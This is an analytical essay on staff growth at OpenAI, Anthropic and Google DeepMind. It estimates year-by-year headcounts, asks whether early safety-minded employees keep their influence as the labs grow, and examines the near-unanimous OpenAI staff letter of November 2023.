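# Headcount growth and the influence of early employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

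## How large the three labs were, year by year

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop the general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks. Organisations that train the most capable models of this kind are usually called frontier labs. All three labs began as small research groups, and each now employs thousands of people, many in jobs that have little to do with research.

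The growth matters partly because some early recruits joined because they thought advanced AI could do serious harm and wanted to help prevent it. Whether such people still have influence in an organisation ten times the size, and whether its staff can still act together, depends on size, departures, ownership, the founders' control and pressure from competitors. Size should be the easiest of these to measure, but published figures for a single lab in a single year can differ by a factor of four.

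### The labs and their first employees

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015, according to Observer (2024). The technology news site The Information reports that Altman had run the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Sutskever was a machine-learning specialist from Google. OpenAI began as a research organisation and became a household name only after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Good headcounts for its first seven years are scarce. The earliest firm figure is the 375 employees that Altman gave in January 2023, which is the closest available count of the people who were there before ChatGPT. A broader definition of an early employee would include everyone who had joined by late 2023.

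All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, as The Information notes, and they founded the company in 2021 with Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must by law balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before offering shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Two years after its founding, the company still had fewer than a hundred staff. The end of 2024 is a convenient cut-off for its early employees because the prospectus gives a count for that date.

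Google DeepMind is the oldest of the three. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its own AI laboratory in California, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*. If the cut-off is 2023, the early employees are the staff of the original DeepMind. But many of the people who joined in the merger had already worked at Google and in AI research, so "early" is less clearly defined here than at the other two labs.

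### Headcounts since 2022

OpenAI roughly doubled during 2023. Victor and Holmes, in *OpenAI Is Making Headlines. It's Also Seeding Talent Across Silicon Valley*, reported 375 full-time employees, matching Altman's figure, and by late in the year The Information put the number at 770. For 2024 there is little beyond Observer's mid-year remark that LinkedIn showed more than 2,000 people, a count of online profiles. The next press figures come from organisation charts titled *OpenAI*, which put the staff at more than 3,000 in November 2025 (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2025), roughly 4,000 by January 2026 (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2026) and roughly 4,500 by late March (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026).

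Also in March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI meant to reach about 8,000 employees by the end of the year. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*), and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (The Indian Express, *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*). The plan implied about a dozen new hires a day (Jacobs, *OpenAI plans to double its workforce as it pivots to enterprise AI*). Adding 3,500 people in a little over nine months does take about twelve hires a day, counting weekends but not replacements for people who leave.

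OpenAI's current headcount is unclear. At the planned pace, it would have had nearly 6,000 staff by mid-July, but the chart that The Information updated on 16 July still showed roughly 4,500. Either hiring fell far behind the plan or The Information hadn't updated that number since March. The second seems more likely, since the site has left an old figure on another chart.

Anthropic's headcount is better documented, thanks to its prospectus. The company grew from 85 people at the start of 2023 to 300 late that year, according to The Information. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports, from the filing, about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also found the 5,300 figure on page 228 of the filing. IBTimes UK adds that headcount rose by about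 170% in the year to September 2026, which implies roughly 1,960 employees in September 2025.

The oldest figure for Google DeepMind is 1,567 employees in 2022, from a blog post by the recruitment-software vendor MokaHR, which is a weak source. A number that exact probably comes from the British company's accounts, but this is a guess. In September 2025, The Information reported that the division had 5,600 employees, up from 2,500 two years earlier. It had already printed both numbers in the same words in March 2025, so the 5,600 dates from then at the latest. The 2,500 could date from early 2023 or that autumn, and so from before or after the merger with Google Brain. A round figure of about 6,000 for 2025 also circulates and is compatible with the 5,600. MokaHR gives a figure of about 8,000 for early 2026, with no visible support.

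| Lab | Date | Headcount | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–February 2023 | 375 | Observer; Victor and Holmes | High: chief executive and press agree |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | The Information | Fairly high: one specialist outlet |
| OpenAI | Mid-2024 | Over 2,000 | Observer | Low: LinkedIn profiles |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | Over 3,000 | Palazzolo and Muppidi | Medium: a floor, possibly dated |
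| OpenAI | January 2026 | About 4,000 | Palazzolo and Muppidi | Medium |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | Palazzolo and colleagues; Tetley | Fairly high: two outlets agree |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 | About 8,000 | Tetley | A reported plan, not a count |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information | Fairly high |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | The Information | Fairly high |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | IBTimes UK | High: from the prospectus |
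| Anthropic | September 2025 | About 1,960 | IBTimes UK | Medium: worked back from the growth rate |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | About 3,000 | The Information | Low: probably out of date |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | IBTimes UK; thezvi | High: from the prospectus |
| Google DeepMind | 2022 | 1,567 | MokaHR | Low: vendor's blog; before the merger |
| Google DeepMind | 2023 | 2,500 | The Information | Medium: month unclear |
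| Google DeepMind | By March 2025 | 5,600 | The Information | Medium: includes teams moved from Google |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | About 6,000 | Unattributed | Low |
| Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | About 8,000 | MokaHR | Very low |

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an essay on the labs' staff and capital, observed that the number of employees at some frontier companies was at least doubling every year. Later figures show the same for two of the three labs. OpenAI's staff doubled about every eleven months between late 2023 and March 2026, and Anthropic's about every eight months between the end of 2024 and September 2026. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) still showed OpenAI and Anthropic with far fewer staff than Google DeepMind. A year later, Anthropic was close to DeepMind's last credible figure and above OpenAI's, although OpenAI's true number by then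 could easily have been higher.

### Why the figures disagree

A prospectus is the best evidence available, because a company is legally responsible for what it tells investors and the count has an exact date. Of the three labs, only Anthropic has one. Press figures usually come from insiders, and Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, warns that they may already be months old when published. In May 2026, The Information put Anthropic's headcount at around 3,000. If the company grew steadily between the counts at the start and end of the prospectus's final year, it would have had nearer 3,700 staff by then.

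Estimates from workforce-data companies, which rely on online profiles, are much less reliable. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives 10,021 employees at OpenAI in June 2026. TrueUp gives 7,000, and Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* gives a total of 2,659 but lists 5,012 in New York alone. The error also varies over time, so it can't be corrected by dividing by a fixed number. Revelio Labs' figure for late 2023 is 3,124, four times the press figure of 770, while its figure for early 2026 is not quite twice the press figure. Profiles can include contractors, people with a loose affiliation and people who have left without updating their page, and the mix of these presumably changes over time.

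By contrast, the estimates for DeepMind are too low. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* estimates 4,013 in March 2026, well below the 5,600 of a year earlier, and AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2025) still gave 2,125 in November 2025. A likely reason is that many people in the division list Google as their employer.

Even with better data, DeepMind's headcount before 2023 would not be comparable with Google DeepMind's after it. The later organisation contains Google Brain and several teams that Google moved in afterwards, including the one that makes the Gemini chatbot, so the rise from 1,567 to 5,600 mixes new hires with transfers of people who already worked for Google. No published figure shows how much of the increase came from each. The merged division's growth rate therefore can't be compared directly with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

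Headcounts are also hard to compare between labs. Epoch AI points out that many OpenAI employees hold support jobs that Google fills outside its AI division. The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic include the salespeople, lawyers and recruiters they have had to hire, while DeepMind can use Google's. If DeepMind has 5,600 people and Anthropic 5,300, DeepMind is probably the larger research organisation, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

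### Research, engineering, product, sales and policy

There is no reliable public breakdown of current staff by function for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus give only a total. Even the commercial estimates have no category for policy staff or for safety-focused staff, meaning people whose job or stated reason for joining is to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. This gap matters because a lab with 5,300 employees is in a different position if 500 of them work on safety than if 50 do.

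The available evidence is about hiring. Epoch AI sorted the labs' job advertisements and found that go-to-market roles (sales and related work) had become the largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Over a year, their share of open roles rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Advertisements are an imperfect guide to a company's staff, because one listing may produce ten hires or none, and a team with many openings may be new. Still, a shift this large at both companies at the same time is hard to explain as noise, and in a year of rapid growth, one quarter's openings become a good part of the next quarter's staff.

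The companies' hiring plans also suggest that researchers were becoming a smaller share of staff. OpenAI planned to expand in 2026 mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales. Jacobs adds that a significant share of the new hires would do "technical ambassadorship", working inside customers' organisations to help them adopt and adapt the technology. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would triple its workforce outside the United States and expand its applied AI team fivefold within the year (Business Standard, *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US*, 2025). OpenAI still planned to hire researchers, so their number there was probably rising even as their share of the staff fell.

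Revelio Labs breaks down staff by role for two of the labs, but this breakdown deserves little trust. It divides OpenAI into finance and operations (35%), sales and marketing (34%) and engineering (31%), with no category for research, and it classifies the company under financial services. For DeepMind it reports 883 people in sales and marketing, which is odd for a division whose products Google sells. Its regional split for DeepMind is more believable, with 56% of staff in North America and 26% in northern Europe, roughly what one would expect after a London laboratory absorbed one from California.

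### How many of the staff were there early

The headcounts limit the share of today's staff who can be early employees. A lab can't have more early employees now than it had staff at the cut-off date, leaving aside the few who quit and came back. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, so even if nobody had left, only about 18% of the later total would have been there before 2025.

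Some people did leave. If 15% of staff left each year, about 707 of the 940 would remain after one and three-quarter years (940 × 0.85^1.75), which is 13% of 5,300. The 15% is only an illustration. *#2 AI Labs*, an analysis of retention across the leading labs, found that 80% of recruits were still at Anthropic after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Those rates imply yearly attrition of about 11%, 12% and 18%. At 11%, the share at Anthropic would be about 15% instead of 13%, so the result does not depend much on the assumed rate.

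With late 2023 as the cut-off, the same ceiling for OpenAI is 770 of 4,500 employees, or 17%. Attrition of 15% a year would lower it to about 12%, and the 18% implied by the retention figures would lower it to 11%. If OpenAI reaches 8,000 employees, the ceiling will fall below 10%. Stricter definitions of "early" give much smaller shares. Even if all of them had stayed, the 375 people at OpenAI in early 2023 would make up 8% of its staff in March 2026, and the 85 at Anthropic at the start of 2023 would make up less than 2% of its staff in September 2026.

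If all 1,567 people DeepMind employed in 2022 had stayed, they would make up 28% of the 5,600 employees reported in 2025. Both headcounts are uncertain, and many of the other 72% had worked at Google for years.

Anthropic had about 1,960 people in September 2025, so at least 63% of those working there a year later had joined within the previous twelve months.

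## How growth can weaken early employees' influence

Early employees may hold senior jobs, know the founders well or be the only people who understand a particular system, so their small share of today's staff doesn't prove that they have lost influence. Growth could weaken their influence in several ways. Newcomers may outnumber them or want different things, and managers may come between them and the people who make decisions. Each early employee may also become easier to replace, and a larger workforce may find it harder to act together. Several of these changes can happen at once, but each would leave different evidence.

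### A smaller share of voices

Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 employees want to delay a product for safety reasons. The lab then hires another 200 people, 60 of whom agree. Even if none of the early employees leaves or changes their mind, supporters of delay fall from 60% of the staff to 40%, although their number has doubled from 60 to 120.

Companies rarely make decisions by employee vote, so headcount growth matters mostly through its effect on informal influence, such as whose opinions new colleagues pick up. Carroll and Harrison, in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, simulated an organisation in which every member influences every other. If all members had equal weight, a group's influence would match its share of the headcount, but in the simulation the weight of each tie changes with how similar the two people are. Early employees could therefore keep more influence than their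 share of the headcount if newcomers resemble them, and less if newcomers mostly listen to each other.

Evidence would support this mechanism if it showed that early employees kept their jobs and their views but began to lose decisions that depend on broad agreement, and lost more of them as their share of the workforce fell. It would count against the mechanism if early employees were already losing such decisions when they were the majority, or if staff opinion had never affected those decisions.

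### Recruits with other motives

Being outnumbered matters much less to early employees if the newcomers agree with them. A common worry is that later recruits come for the salary rather than the mission that drew the early ones. This may overstate the early recruits' commitment to the mission, because people in Silicon Valley also join young companies expecting the earliest shares to make the most money.

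In a 1991 article, "Keeping the Faith", and a later book, *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll studied how organisations preserve their values. The book's formal model has three components. Hiring determines what values people bring with them, socialisation is how they take on the organisation's values after they arrive, and employee turnover determines who stays. Harrison and Carroll used computer simulations to follow the results as organisations grow or shrink.

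A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why growth alone doesn't settle the outcome. Give each employee a score from 0 to 1 for how closely they share the founders' values. Let *h* be the fraction of staff who are new each year, *r* the average score of new recruits, and *s* the fraction of the remaining gap to 1 that existing staff close in a year. The company's average score then settles at

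(*hr* + (1 − *h*)*s*) / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*s*).

If the company doubles every year and nobody leaves, half its staff are new each year, so *h* is 0.5. With recruits starting at 0.4 and existing staff closing half the gap each year, the average settles at 0.60. It settles at about 0.87 if the company selects recruits who start at 0.8. A slower-growing company, where a fifth of the staff are new each year, reaches 0.80 with recruits who start at 0.4. Careful selection can therefore keep a company that doubles every year closer to its founders' values than a slower-growing company that selects less carefully.

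Fast growth therefore does most damage when a company hires with little regard for recruits' values and has no time to teach them its own. Without socialisation, the average eventually falls to the recruits' own score at any rate of growth, and faster growth only speeds the fall. The calculation is also too optimistic in assuming that newcomers learn the founders' values. When half the staff arrived this year, many people will learn how things are done from colleagues who are nearly as new.

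Departures can strengthen or weaken early employees' influence. Using a theoretical model, Carroll found that encouraging people who don't fit to leave voluntarily produces a more uniform culture, according to Stanford GSB (2006), where he taught. He warned that the result depends on the model's specific assumptions. The original culture may also not survive, because after a few years of fast hiring the people who don't fit may be the early employees.

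Whether people chose to join the company also matters. Kim (2018) used US census data to compare regular hires at technology firms with workers who joined when the firm bought their start-up. The acquired workers left at higher rates, which Kim attributes to a poor match, since most of them had no say in the sale. Employees whose company moves them to another division might be in a similar position, although they already know the company.

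The best way to test whether early and late recruits have different motives is to compare people who do the same job, because a gap between early researchers and recently hired salespeople could come entirely from the difference in their jobs. If researchers hired in different years sign, vote or object at about the same rate, different motives are unlikely to explain much of any overall gap between early and late recruits.

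### Management layers and restricted information

A researcher in a lab of 50 people can take an objection directly to the chief executive, but in a lab of 4,000 the objection may have to pass through several managers, any of whom can soften or drop it. Larger companies also tend to limit who can read sensitive documents, partly because each additional reader could leak them. An early employee may then learn about a decision only after it has been made.

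Research on start-ups gives some indirect evidence. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) studies what happens when a young company abandons its founders' ideas about how to treat employees. It uses data from a project on 173 technology firms in Silicon Valley, most of them no more than ten years old. Of these, 101 supplied usable figures on turnover, giving 327 yearly observations between 1991 and 1995.

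Interviewers asked the founders what model of organisation they'd had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executives the same about the present. The researchers then classified the answers on three dimensions:

- what would keep people at the firm: a family-like bond, interesting work or money;
- how the firm would choose them: for their skills, their long-term potential or their cultural fit;
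- how it would control their work: through peers and culture, professional standards, formal procedures or direct supervision.

Most of the coherent combinations fell into five types. A "commitment" firm, for example, relied on family-like bonds, cultural fit and peer pressure, while a "bureaucracy" hired for skills and relied on formal procedures. Of the 94 firms with enough information, 5 had founders who started with a bureaucratic model, but 23 had chief executives with one by the time of the interviews.

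Firms that had moved further from the founder's model lost more staff. The simplest regression in the article predicts annual turnover of about 7% for a firm that had changed on none of the three dimensions, and about 21% for one that had changed on all of them. (The article gives a gap of only about 4 percentage points because it squares the difference between the square roots of the two rates instead of subtracting one rate from the other.) Moves towards bureaucracy generally raised turnover, although the largest such effect comes from a single company.

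Long-serving staff seem to have left in the greatest numbers. For each dimension on which a firm had changed, the share of employees with at least five years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5.1 points higher. These figures account for recent turnover, so they don't just reflect higher overall turnover at firms that changed. Baron and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory.

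Size had no consistent effect on turnover once the researchers controlled for other factors. This suggests that early employees react more to changes in how a company treats them than to the number of new colleagues. Growth may prompt such changes, but a company can also grow without making them.

These results have several limitations. Baron and colleagues couldn't tell when firms changed their organizational model, so high turnover might sometimes have come before the change, though they give several reasons to doubt this. Founders described their original intentions from memory, and the median firm had about 40 employees, far fewer than any of the three labs has now. The study also measured how leaders meant to control work, which is at best a rough guide to who had access to what information.

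If management layers and secrecy are weakening early employees' influence, those employees should be learning about decisions late, or their objections should be stopping with a middle manager when similar ones used to reach the top. If they took part in the discussion with all the documents and still lost the argument, something else was responsible.

### Easier replacement

When only five people at a lab know how to train its largest model, the lab has to take it seriously when one of them threatens to resign. Once 200 people can do the work, one resignation is an inconvenience. Early employees could lose influence in this way even if everyone still agreed with them.

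Total headcount is a poor guide to how easily an early employee can be replaced, because that depends on how many other people could do the same work. Hiring a thousand salespeople doesn't make a researcher easier to replace. Growth across the industry may strengthen a researcher's position, because more employers compete for the same skills.

Losing people can hurt a young company. Among the 54 firms for which Baron and colleagues had complete data, revenue later grew more slowly at those with higher turnover. But this average over small firms can't show how the harm from losing one person changes as a company grows.

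Good evidence for this mechanism would be a lab that used to change its plans to keep certain people but now lets people with similar skills leave without much trouble. Large concessions to individual researchers would be evidence against it. A pay rise would be weaker evidence against it, because a company may pay someone a great deal without giving them any say over its plans.

### Harder coordination in a larger group

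Early employees might also lose influence because growth makes it harder for the whole workforce to pressure management. The classic argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. When everyone in a group will enjoy what the group wins, each member would prefer to let the others do the work. Olson argued that this free-rider problem gets worse as groups grow, because each member receives a smaller share of the benefit from their own effort.

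*The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) illustrates Olson's logic with a professor who is considering buying a $500 computer terminal that everyone in her department can use. In a department of ten, she gets a tenth of the benefit, so the purchase makes sense only if she values full access to a computer at more than $5,000. In a department of 100, she would have to value it at more than $50,000.

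Oliver and Marwell accept the reasoning but say it applies only when the cost rises with the number of people who benefit. Many of the things that groups campaign for have a fixed cost. Lobbying for a tax exemption, for example, costs about the same whether one company will benefit or a thousand. When the cost is fixed, a larger group has an advantage, because it is more likely to include a few people with enough determination and resources to do the job, whom Oliver and Marwell call the critical mass.

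If one person in 100 is willing and able to bear the whole burden alone, a random group of ten has about a 10% chance of including such a person. The chance is about 63% for a group of 100 and almost 100% for a group of 1,000.

Larger groups can even need fewer contributors. In another of their examples, computer users want to buy a shared program for $125. If everyone would give $5, it takes 25 people, whatever the group's size. But if people differ in what they would give, and a few would give much more than the average, a larger group has more of these generous members. The minimum then falls to 15 people in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000.

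How growth affects employees' influence at AI labs depends largely on what they are trying to do. A safety policy covers everyone once the company adopts it, and a well-argued memo takes no more work to write at a company of 5,000 than at one of 500. Oliver and Marwell's argument fits these cases better than Olson's. But a larger company can keep operating with more people absent, so the number of employees needed for an effective strike probably grows with the workforce.

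Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira's *A Theory of the Critical Mass* makes a similar distinction between cases where a few people provide the benefit while everyone else does nothing, and cases where a few people make the early contributions that bring many others in. It finds that a few people are most likely to do everything when each further contribution adds less than the one before. A public warning from senior researchers is probably like this, since the hundredth name adds less than the first few.

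Experiments also suggest that Olson was too pessimistic about large groups. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* describes laboratory experiments in which large groups, of up to 100 people, could provide a shared benefit even though one person's contribution hardly mattered. But the participants weren't risking their jobs. Olson allowed for selective incentives, which are private rewards for people who take part or penalties for those who don't. An employer can also use such rewards and penalties to discourage action, for example by promoting people who stay quiet.

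Oliver and Marwell do see one serious difficulty for large groups: the few people willing to act may never find one another. Early employees may have an advantage because many of them worked together when everyone fitted in one office. Their old friendships could matter more than the company's size, unless reorganisations or new offices have separated them.

### When each person waits for others

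Even people who want the same thing may wait to see who else joins. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Strikes were one of his examples, since being one of only a few strikers is risky, especially for people with insecure jobs.

His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people on the verge of a riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will start alone, one has a threshold of 1 and will join after seeing one person riot, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the crowd's attitudes would be almost exactly the same, but the riot would end with one rioter because nobody would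 join after seeing only one person act.

Granovetter also found a similar effect with a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds. He kept the average threshold at 25 out of 100 people and varied only how widely the thresholds differed. About six people joined when the standard deviation was just below 12.2, and nearly all 100 joined when it was just above. A survey of average opinion at a lab could therefore be a poor guide to whether its staff will act.

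The effect of cautious newcomers on such a group depends on whether people respond to the number who have acted or the proportion. Suppose a lab has 100 people, of whom 20 would act alone and the other 80 have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 80. The first 20 act, another 20 follow, and eventually everyone joins. The lab then hires 100 people who would never take part.

If the original staff decide based on the number of people acting, all 100 still act, although the participation rate for the whole company falls to 50%. But if their thresholds are percentages, the 20 who start are now only 10% of the workforce. Ten more people join them, which raises participation to 15%, and the total gradually rises to 39 and stops. Sixty-one early employees who would have acted before the hiring now stay out, though their attitudes haven't changed.

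Employees deciding whether to join a protest could plausibly consider either the number of protesters or their proportion of the workforce. Someone who fears punishment may care mainly about the number, because managers can't easily sack 100 people at once. Someone who thinks the company will give in only if it can't function without the protesters will care about the proportion.

People also pay more attention to some colleagues than to others. In one of Granovetter's calculations, a person will join once 50% of a group of 100 has acted, and 48 people have. He has 20 friends in the group, 15 of whom have acted. If he counts each friend twice, the total becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. Close-knit early employees could prompt one another to act in this way, even inside a much larger company.

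Friendships don't always help, though. When Granovetter and his colleagues added them to the crowd of 100 that would otherwise all have rioted, the most common result was a single rioter. Such chains break easily, and real people may be less sensitive to small changes than the arithmetic implies. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome more predictable, because the outcome then depends less on the group's exact mix of people.

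A large organisation may also have more disputes that could lead to protests. If each dispute has a 10% chance of setting off a large protest, ten independent disputes have about a 65% chance of setting off at least one. Growth could therefore increase the number of protests at a company even while it lowers the share of staff who join each one.

Showing that coordination is the problem requires finding people who privately support an action but stay out because too few others have joined. A falling participation rate isn't enough, because the newcomers may simply disagree with the action. If a much larger workforce acts quickly and almost unanimously, its size can't have been much of an obstacle on that occasion.

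### Explanations that don't depend on growth

Early employees may never have had much power. If founders and investors always made the important decisions, staff could have felt influential only because the founders agreed with them. When the founders changed their minds, perhaps because they needed money, the staff would have discovered how little say they had. This could look like an effect of growth, since companies usually raise money and hire at the same time.

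Baron and colleagues found some support for the idea that leaders matter more than headcount. Turnover rose with the time since a firm first took venture capital, but this effect became much weaker once they controlled for the chief executive's model of employment. They suspect that investors push firms towards bureaucracy and help replace early staff. Replacing the chief executive had little separate effect once they controlled for changes to the founder's model. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) later compared the two changes directly. According to Stanford GSB's summary (2007), changing the employment model did more damage to young firms than replacing a founder with an outside chief executive.

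A founder who stays doesn't necessarily protect the original way of working. *Labor Pains* found weak evidence, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, that changing a company's organizational model drives out more people when the first chief executive is still in charge. The paper suggests that employees find it harder to accept a change from the person who made the original promises. The most useful evidence for separating the effects of founder control from those of growth would be a dispute from a lab's early years in which most staff opposed the founders. If the founders easily got their way, the staff didn't have the power to stop them, so later hiring can't have taken it away.

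Another possibility is that the dissenters left. At 13% turnover a year, the average in Baron and colleagues' sample, 57% of an original group would remain after four years and 43% after six. At 26% a year, just under 30% would remain after four years and 16% after six. A lab could therefore lose most of its early staff even without growing.

The effects of growth and departures on early employees' influence are hard to separate when growth causes the departures. An employee may resign because the company has become bureaucratic, which may have happened because it hired 2,000 people. Departures are the better explanation if influence fell soon after a group of critics resigned, while headcount barely changed, but they explain little if the critics stayed and kept losing internal disputes.

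Competition could also have changed everyone's priorities, including early employees'. Someone who wanted to delay a release in 2021 might now think that delay would only let a less careful rival take the lead. Early employees could then still have plenty of influence and be using it to support faster releases. Signs of this would include early and late recruits changing their views together, and labs of very different sizes relaxing similar rules soon after the same move by a competitor, since growth would be unlikely to affect all those labs at the same moment.

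### How growth could strengthen safety staff

Growth could also help the people who worry most about safety. Suppose a lab has 30 safety researchers among 300 employees and later has 200 among 5,000. Their share falls from 10% to 4%, but their number grows nearly sevenfold. They can test more models and study problems that a team of 30 would have to ignore. By Oliver and Marwell's reasoning, a larger group is also more likely to include a few people willing to take a serious personal risk.

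This can work even if later recruits care less. Suppose one in 100 of the original staff would take such a risk, but only one in 1,000 of the newcomers. A lab with 100 original staff has about a 63% chance of including at least one such person. If they all stay and the lab hires 900 newcomers, the chance rises to about 85%.

A larger company may also turn informal influence into formal authority. A respected researcher in a small lab might delay a release by persuading the founders, while a safety team in a large lab might have a written right to review every model and stop its release. That right doesn't depend on how many salespeople the company employs, and it can remain after the person who first held it leaves. But leaders can usually rewrite internal rules, and a team that has never stopped a release may have less power than the rules suggest. The clearest evidence of real authority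 would be a case in which safety staff stopped or delayed a release that senior executives wanted, and the executives accepted the decision.

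## The letter almost all OpenAI staff signed in November 2023

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed as chief executive. The company had doubled in size since February, so the number of signatures suggests that fast growth does not stop a workforce from acting together.

### The weekend before the letter

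At the time, a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking staff or investors. Three of the board's six members, Altman and his co-founders Brockman and Sutskever, worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre.

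On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman. They accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

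The directors said little about why they had dismissed Altman, and the company's senior managers soon turned against them. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told the board they would quit unless it explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate his return. The board instead replaced Murati as chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

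Late that night, Microsoft, which had pledged to invest up to $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them. The Information (2023) reported the offer at 12.17 a.m. Pacific time on Monday and the staff letter at 6.49 a.m. The letter mentions Microsoft's "newly announced" subsidiary, so someone must have finished the text between the two reports.

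### Who wrote it and what it demanded

It isn't clear who drafted the letter. Fortune (2023) reported that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped, but named neither the firm nor a source. The text also suggests help from someone close to the executives. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes a passage describing how the leadership team had worked "around the clock" with the board to find a solution, and most employees wouldn't have seen those talks. The letter may not have begun among ordinary staff, but that doesn't make the signatures less genuine.

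The signatories' main demand was that every current director resign and that Altman and Brockman return, The Guardian reported. They also wanted new independent directors, according to McKay's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. They accused the board of damaging the company and its mission, and of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI. They also alleged that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission.

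The letter's threat to resign was less definite than most headlines implied. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. They also promised to take this step "imminently" if the board refused their demands, but because of the word "may", someone could sign without firmly committing to leave.

### From 500 signatures to 747 in a day

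The letter already had about 500 signatures when it became public, not counting those of Murati, Sutskever and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, according to Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023). In *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*, Vance, Ludlow and Savov later counted about 600. McKay recorded the rise over the rest of the day but gave no time zone, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported the day's final total.

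| Monday 20 November | Signatures | Share of 770 staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning | About 500 | 65% | Reuters |
| No time given | About 600 | 78% | Vance and colleagues |
| 11.45 a.m. | Over 650 | 84% | McKay |
| 2.11 p.m. | Over 700 | 91% | McKay |
| 6.58 p.m. | Over 737 | 96% | McKay |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |

The participation rate was therefore 97%. The exact count is slightly uncertain. The Associated Press had a copy of the letter but couldn't confirm that every signature came from an employee, it reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still gave a figure of at least 725, which would lower the rate to 94% but not affect the argument.

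### Recent recruits signed too

At least 395 of the 770 employees, or 51%, had joined in the nine months since February, when OpenAI had 375. Many employees can't have known most of their colleagues for long.

These recruits must have signed at about the same rate as everyone else, since only 23 employees didn't sign. If all 23 were recent recruits, 372 of the 395 recruits signed, or 94%. If all 23 had been there since February, 352 of the 375 earlier employees signed, also 94%. Allowing for some departures during the year would change these figures only slightly.

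The letter is strong evidence against the claim that growth makes collective action infeasible. The workforce had just doubled, yet employees organised overnight and almost all had signed by the following evening. It also counts against the idea that early and late recruits differ too much in what they want to act together, although the two groups may have signed for different reasons.

The letter is weaker evidence about a much larger lab. At OpenAI's March 2026 headcount of about 4,500, the same participation rate would mean about 4,365 signatures. Collecting them online might not be much harder, but another company would have to offer jobs to nearly six times as many people to make the threat equally believable. Far more of those people would work in sales or support roles that the other company might not need to fill.

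### Why so many people signed

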